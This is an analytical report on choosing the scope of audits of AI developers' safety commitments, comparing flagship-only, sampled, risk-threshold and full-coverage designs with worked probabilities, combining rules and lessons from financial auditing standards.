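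Several other safeguards already exist in some form. AEF-1 includes questions about test conditions and conflicts of interest, and outsiders know about SecureBio's four days because SecureBio disclosed them. Desai recommends that assessors disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, submit to independent quality review and list in their reports what they excluded. OpenAI's pilot has protocols for dispute resolution, conflict-of-interest disclosure, cooling-off periods and publication. Under the accord, an auditor can also take a disagreement to the board committee. This is more useful if the committee's members approved the scope at the start and have to approve any later cut.

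Disclosure lets readers discount a narrow audit, but it didn't give SecureBio more time. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside evaluators can't change a company's behaviour without other tools, including measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks and a duty to fix what the evaluators find. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A legal minimum scope would strengthen the auditor's position most, because a company could no longer get easier terms by choosing a different auditor.

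## Weighing a narrow scope against a wide one

An audit of one model per company is cheap and easy to read, but it can miss failures in most of what a company releases. A wider audit finds more failures, but it takes longer and needs a rule for combining several results into one verdict. An auditor can estimate this extra work before starting.

### What each extra model costs

The two scorers in the study by Wang and colleagues disagreed on 117 of 480 judgements, which covered 30 indicators for each of 16 companies. If an auditor scored half of the indicators on four models per company instead of one, each company would need 15 + (15 × 4) = 75 judgements, and all 16 would need 1,200. At the same rate of disagreement, the auditor would have about 293 disputes to settle. Repeating only the ten indicators that concern new releases would reduce the total to 960 judgements and 234 disputes.

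If each scorer spends 20 minutes on a judgement and four people spend ten minutes on each dispute, the original audit would take one person about 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. The 1,200-judgement version would take about 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks. This probably overstates the difference, because a company's models share some documents and a dispute about what counts as a result of adversarial testing needs settling only once.

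Clearer questions would also save time by reducing disagreements. For the 2025 Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues made 1,300 judgements and disagreed on 138. At that rate, 1,200 judgements would produce about 127 disagreements, 10 more than in the narrower study of the White House commitments. Auditors of commitments may disagree more often, because it is easier to judge whether a company has disclosed a particular fact than whether it "empowers" its trust and safety team.

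Scoring is a small part of the work. The 2025 index took its team a year, including about two months for the first round of scoring. The researchers spent roughly the first four months designing the questions and getting outside reviews of them, work that stays about the same however many models they score. Other work grows with the number of models. Companies had four weeks, or up to six on request, to prepare a report on one flagship model. After seeing their first scores, they corrected or clarified an average of 18.9 answers out of 100, which helped raise the average score by 9.7 points. An auditor who adds models but skips this exchange will leave many errors in the results.

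A wide scope can also reduce participation. One company declined to take part in the 2025 index, telling the researchers that its team was too busy to prepare a report. Asking for four reports would probably lead more companies to decline.

AI agents can do some of the searching. Wan and colleagues tried one on the six companies that had sent no report, while team members searched by hand. For each company, the agent missed information that people had found for an average of eight questions, but found more than they had for 13. It did best with facts scattered across many pages and worse on questions that required reading a few documents closely, such as model cards. It also returned irrelevant material, so experts had to check its findings. An agent could help an auditor find the documents for extra models, but the release indicators depend mainly on reading those documents closely.

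### How many failures a sample misses

An inside auditor looking for two skipped reviews among 12 models has the same odds as an outsider looking for two missing safety reports among a year's 12 releases. If either auditor picks *n* of the 12 at random, the chance of missing both failures is (12 − *n*)(11 − *n*) ÷ 132.

| Releases examined | Chance of missing both failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
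| 3 | 55% |
| 6 | 23% |
| 9 | 5% |
| 11 or 12 | 0% |

The auditor has to examine nine of the 12 releases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the failures, so sampling saves little work.

A small sample is even worse for estimating how many reports are missing. An auditor who examines three releases can find zero, one or two without a report. Scaled up to all 12 releases, those results give estimates of zero, four or eight missing reports, none of which matches the true number, two. With six releases, the possible estimates are zero, two and four, and the auditor gets the right number 55% of the time.

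Small samples describe the whole industry better than they describe any one company. Suppose all 16 companies had the same record and the auditor examined three releases from each. Among those 48 releases, the auditor would expect to find eight missing reports, or about 17%, with a typical error of 5 percentage points. For a single company, the typical error is nearly 20 points. Three releases per company are therefore enough to support a claim about the industry, but too few to rank companies.

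### Why a flagship is not a random draw

An audit of only the flagship has a sample of one, but the 83% in the table doesn't apply to it because that figure is for a release chosen at random. The flagship is usually the model that the company has tested and documented most carefully. If both missing reports are for lesser models, an audit of the flagship will miss them, and repeating it next year won't help if the company keeps documenting its flagship well.

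Covering only flagship models probably makes companies look better than they are on red-teaming and public reporting. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI published a system card for o3 but not for GPT-4.1. There are exceptions, such as xAI's release of its flagship, Grok 4, without a report. A flagship can also have little evidence on record because it is new, as Amazon's Nova did when Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence.

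For promises about safeguards, the bias may be in the opposite direction. The strongest model usually has the most dangerous abilities, so it may be harder to control than the company's smaller models. An auditor who examined only the flagship would then judge the company on its hardest case. The White House study doesn't show how large either effect is, because the researchers scored no company on more than one model.

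### Rules for combining several results

Suppose a company has four models, A to D, and has published safety reports on A and C. Model A is the flagship and handles 20% of the company's usage. Model B handles 60%, model C 15% and model D 5%.

| Rule | Result | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship only | 100% | The company's most prominent model |
| Simple average | 50% | How often the company reports |
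| All must pass | Fail | Whether the company reported on every model |
| Weighted by use | 35% | The share of usage that the reports cover |

The weighted result depends on which models lack a report. If the company had reported on A and B instead, the weighted result would rise to 80%, while the simple average would stay at 50%.

The rule for deciding whether a company kept a promise should follow the promise's wording. The White House red-teaming promise, for example, calls for the strict rule that all must pass. An average is better for showing progress, because a company that goes from two reports out of four to three has improved but still fails the strict rule. Weighting by use suits harms such as bias, but it has the same drawbacks as choosing a flagship by use.

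The strict rule puts companies with many models at a disadvantage. Suppose every company has a 95% chance of documenting any given release. A company with one release then passes 95% of the time, one with four releases 81% (0.95⁴), and one with 12 releases 54%. Averaging across releases removes this disadvantage, but a company with a single release can score only 0% or 100%. The auditor should therefore publish the counts as well as the percentage, since "1 of 1" and "12 of 12" are very different records but both score 100%.

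Companies can also raise their average by adding easy cases. If the company with four models released four small variants and documented them all, its average would rise from 50% to 75%, even if it still had no report on B or D. The auditor should decide before scoring whether variants count separately.

A wide average can also hide the most serious failure. Suppose an auditor scores a company's 12 models on the ten release indicators, and the company fails only one of the 120 judgements because it never tested whether its strongest model could help with biological weapons. The company scores 99.2%. An audit of that model alone would give it nine out of ten, which at least suggests a problem. To prevent this, the auditor can list the most important failures in advance and report them separately from the average, though companies will dispute what belongs on the list.

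Even so, a single score per company can be useful. Wang and colleagues cite research by Kogen on the 2018 edition of the Corporate Accountability Index, which scores telecommunication and technology companies on their respect for users' rights. Kogen read internal documents, interviewed representatives of companies and civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements newsworthy information that was easy to understand. A table of 12 models and four combining rules would be harder to use in a campaign or a headline. An auditor can publish one main score and include the results for each model as supporting detail.

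### How companies respond to the scope

Including a question in an index may lead companies to publish an answer. At the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 White House signatories had earned no points for protecting model weights. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies in their index disclosed how they prevent theft of their flagship model's weights, partly because some had made new disclosures for the index. The two studies cover different companies and use different criteria, so the gap between their results suggests this effect but doesn't measure the improvement.

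The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 index all scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Under a flagship-only audit, a company with that attitude would document its flagship adequately and put no effort into documenting its other models.

Adding a few randomly chosen models to a flagship-only audit can give a company a reason to document all its models, even though such a small sample would often miss a failure. Suppose a safety report costs $100,000 in staff time. If the audit covers only the flagship, the company loses nothing by skipping the reports on its other 11 models. If the auditor also picks two of those 11 at random, each has an 18% chance of selection. Writing the report then pays if getting caught without one would cost the company more than $550,000 in lost reputation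 and business.

Sampling models works only if the company can't predict the draw or add to the record after it. The auditor should therefore stop accepting evidence before drawing the models. Otherwise the company could wait for the draw and write two reports instead of 11.

Wide scopes also create bad incentives. If an auditor only counts reports, a company can reuse one template for every model. It can also describe a new model as an update to an old one. A narrow audit gives the auditor more time to read each report and notice if it contains no results.

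### What carries over from financial auditing

Financial auditors have long had to decide how much to examine, because a large company records far more transactions than anyone could check. In the US, auditors of listed companies follow standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Under its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, auditors decide whether to accept some uncertainty by weighing the cost and time of examining everything against the harm of a wrong conclusion. If that comparison doesn't justify any uncertainty, they have to examine everything. That logic supports checking whether each of the AI developers' releases has a report, and sampling only when choosing which reports to read closely.

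Several of the standard's rules translate well:

- **Important items.** The auditor individually examines any item for which sampling would be too risky, such as one where an error alone could be too large to accept, and samples only from the rest. A flagship is an item of this kind, so its result describes the flagship and says little about the other models.
- **A chance of selection for every item.** Australia's AUASB has the same rule. A flagship-only audit breaks it, because lesser models have no chance of selection.
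- **Similar groups.** Separating items into groups with something in common can reduce the sample an auditor needs. An auditor might separate general-purpose models, specialised models and small derivatives.
- **Missing items.** An auditor can't find unrecorded bills by sampling the recorded ones, but can look at payments made after the end of the period. Likewise, a company's list of flagship models won't reveal the others. An outside auditor can check the model names in the API documentation and in cloud marketplaces, while one with inside access can start from the records of training runs.
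- **Missing documents.** If the auditor can't examine an item, the first step is to assume that it contains an error and see whether the conclusion changes. More work is necessary only if it does. The same test suits models whose coverage is uncertain.

Materiality is the other useful idea. Under US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely have thought it significantly changed the overall picture. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* requires auditors to set materiality as a specific amount when they plan their work, with lower amounts for sensitive matters such as conflicts of interest. For a company with several business units, the acceptable error in each unit must be smaller than the materiality level for the whole company, because small errors add up. The PCAOB's *AS 2101* expects the lead auditor to be more involved where the risk of a material error is greater.

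An auditor of AI commitments can spend more time on riskier models and distinguish minor failures from serious ones. For example, a company's failure to test its strongest model for dangerous biological knowledge should change how people view the company, whereas a failure to list appropriate uses for a small translation model probably wouldn't.

But auditing AI commitments differs from financial auditing in several ways. Financial errors can be added up in dollars, but a missing bias test and a missing weapons test have no common unit, so an auditor of AI commitments can't set materiality as an amount. The PCAOB accepts that auditors usually can't design procedures to find errors that matter only for reasons other than their size, and almost all failures in an audit of AI commitments are of that kind.

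Financial audits can also involve far more items. In one PCAOB example, an auditor draws 50 items from 1,000. If a sixth of the 1,000 contained errors, the sample would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of missing every error. A sample of three from 12 releases covers a much larger share, but if two of the 12 were failures, it would miss both more than half the time. The standard also gives 5% and 10% as examples of an acceptable rate of lapses in a company's controls. For 12 releases, those rates come to 0.6 and 1.2, so the auditor could accept at most one missing report.

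An auditor who chooses models by risk partly needs the results they are looking for in advance, because nobody knows for certain how dangerous a model is until somebody tests it. An auditor who guessed the risk of GPT-5.3-Codex from its product description, for example, might have skipped it. Financial auditors don't have this problem when they choose invoices by size, because they can see the size before deciding whether to examine the invoice.

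Financial auditors have one kind of reader to keep in mind, the "reasonable investor". Readers of an AI audit may include a security official, a hospital buying software and a parent, and they won't agree on which failures matter, so the auditor has to state whose decisions the audit is meant to inform.

### Designs in between

Suppose again that a company made 12 releases in a year and published no report on two lesser models. Twenty of the 30 indicators need one judgement each, and the ten release indicators each need one judgement for every model the auditor examines in full. Checking only whether a report exists adds one judgement per model.

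| Design | Judgements per company | Chance of missing both failures |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship only | 30 | 100% |
| Flagship and a quick check of every other release | 41 | 0% |
| Flagship and two others drawn at random | 50 | 65% |
| Flagship and two models above a risk threshold | 50 | 100% if both unreported models fall below the threshold |
| All 12 in full | 140 | 0% |

Auditing the flagship and two randomly drawn models gives every model some chance of selection, so the company has a reason to document them all. The auditor can also read the selected reports properly. But two draws are too few for a reliable estimate, and a company that is usually careful can look careless if one of the drawn models happens to be poorly documented. The auditor should report the flagship's result separately and use only the drawn models to estimate the company's record on the other 11 models.

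Auditing the **flagship plus every model above a risk threshold** puts the effort where a failure could do the most harm. This scope would have included GPT-5.3-Codex, but probably not GPT-4.1. It usually depends on the company's own risk ratings, which the company can delay or withhold, and on thresholds that the company can raise. An auditor can reduce this problem by including any model that the company couldn't rule out as reaching the dangerous level. As models improve, more will cross a fixed threshold, and the audit will gradually expand to cover nearly all of them.

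An auditor can check for a report each time a company releases a model, instead of once a year. An earlier version of the PCAOB sampling standard recommended methods that could select items from the entire period under audit, and checking every release covers the whole year. For 16 companies with 12 releases each, this means 192 quick checks a year, or about four a week. The auditor learns of a missing report within weeks, while users can still act on it. But a one-page report with no results would pass, and the check would miss models that the company never releases.

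An auditor could also cover only the few most important models, such as those that together account for 90% of a company's usage. Wan and colleagues took a similar approach to data sources and asked about a company's five largest instead of all of them, because companies had disclosed nothing in response to broader questions. Covering a few models is more informative than covering the flagship alone, but a company could predict which models were safe to neglect.

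For promises to publish, the release check is the most efficient method, since it finds every missing report with 11 extra judgements. For promises about safeguards, the risk threshold works better. The random draw is most useful for judging the quality of the reports. An auditor could combine all three by examining five models in full (the flagship, two above the risk threshold and two drawn at random) and running only the release check on the other seven. That takes 20 + 50 + 7 = 77 judgements per company, a little over half the number needed to examine all 12 models in full. For 16 companies, the total is 1,232, about the same as scoring half the indicators on four models per company.

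### What to put in a scope statement

A scope statement should let another auditor select the same models and understand what the verdict covers. The company in this example is invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Promise | White House commitments, September 2023 text, compared with the company's best earlier release |
| Company's role | Trains its own models and sells them through an API; doesn't resell other companies' models |
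| Period and evidence | Releases from 1 January to 1 December 2026; documents published by 31 December |
| Models examined in full | Five models, each with its version, access channel and safeguards |
| Models given a quick check | Seven, listed by name |
| Models left out | Two internal models mentioned in a blog post, because no document describes them; one model that might not be in scope |
| Selection rule | Highest score on a named index on 1 December; risk rating of High or above; two drawn at random after 31 December |
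| Type of evidence | Company documents and one questionnaire; the company declined to answer four questions |
| Combining rule | Simple average, with counts; serious failures reported separately |

The list of models left out is the easiest entry to forget, because an auditor naturally writes about the models that produced results. Readers need this entry most to judge what the audit could have missed. For the random draw, the auditor can publish the numbered list of models beforehand and use a public random number, such as a lottery result on a date fixed in advance, so that nobody can suspect the auditor of choosing the models.

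Wang and colleagues praise a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments and the actions it has taken on each. If companies published similar pages that also listed the models each commitment covers, auditors would have a starting list, though they would still have to check it for omissions.

The verdict should match the scope. This evidence can support the claim that the company published reports on 10 of the 12 releases the auditor identified. The broader claim that the company keeps its reporting promise would be false under the strict rule, and an auditor who examined only the flagship would have no basis for it.

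### Re-scoring under a second scope

An auditor can test how much the scope matters by rescoring the companies under a second reasonable scope and comparing the rankings. Only the indicators that the change affects have to be judged again. Outsiders can run such tests on the scores Wang and colleagues published.

One simple test is to count only the ten indicators on red-teaming and public reporting, as an auditor interested only in new releases would. These are the largest changes in the study's grid of scores:

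| Company | Rank on all 30 indicators | Rank on the ten release indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Joint 8th | Joint 2nd |
| Cohere | 11th | Joint 7th |
| Microsoft | 4th | Joint 7th |
| Palantir | 10th | Joint 13th |

The two rankings are fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean identical rankings). Some of that similarity is automatic, because the ten indicators are also among the 30. Apple comes last in both rankings. But the six members of the Frontier Model Forum no longer outscore every other company, because Nvidia moves ahead of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

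Before scoring more models, the auditor can also work out how much a wider scope could change the ranking. Suppose the auditor adds a second model for each company and averages its score on the ten release indicators with the flagship's. OpenAI earned 17 points on the other 20 indicators and eight on the release indicators for its flagship. Its second model must score between zero and ten, so its new total would lie between 17 + (8 + 0) ÷ 2 = 21 and 17 + (8 + 10) ÷ 2 = 26.

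| Company | Published total | Possible total with a second model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 21 to 26 |
| Anthropic | 24 | 19 to 24 |
| Google | 23 | 19 to 24 |
| Microsoft | 22 | 19 to 24 |
| Amazon and Meta | 20 each | 16.5 to 21.5 |
| IBM | 16 | 13 to 18 |
| Salesforce | 15 | 13 to 18 |

None of the other eight companies could score above 17.5. The top four would therefore stay ahead of all ten companies outside the forum, whatever the second models scored. The order within the top four could change completely, and Amazon or Meta could fall behind IBM. These are extreme limits, because a company's general usage policy will usually earn at least one point for any of its models.

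The ranges also show where extra work is worthwhile. An auditor claiming only that the top four lead the companies outside the forum doesn't need to score any more models. To claim that OpenAI is first, the auditor would have to score a second model for each of the six forum members, which takes 60 judgements, compared with 160 to do the same for all the companies.

The rule for combining the models' scores also affects the result. If both models had to pass an indicator for the company to earn the point, Anthropic's total could fall as low as 14, while IBM's could stay at 16. Under that rule, the auditor couldn't claim that Anthropic was ahead of IBM without scoring each company's second model.
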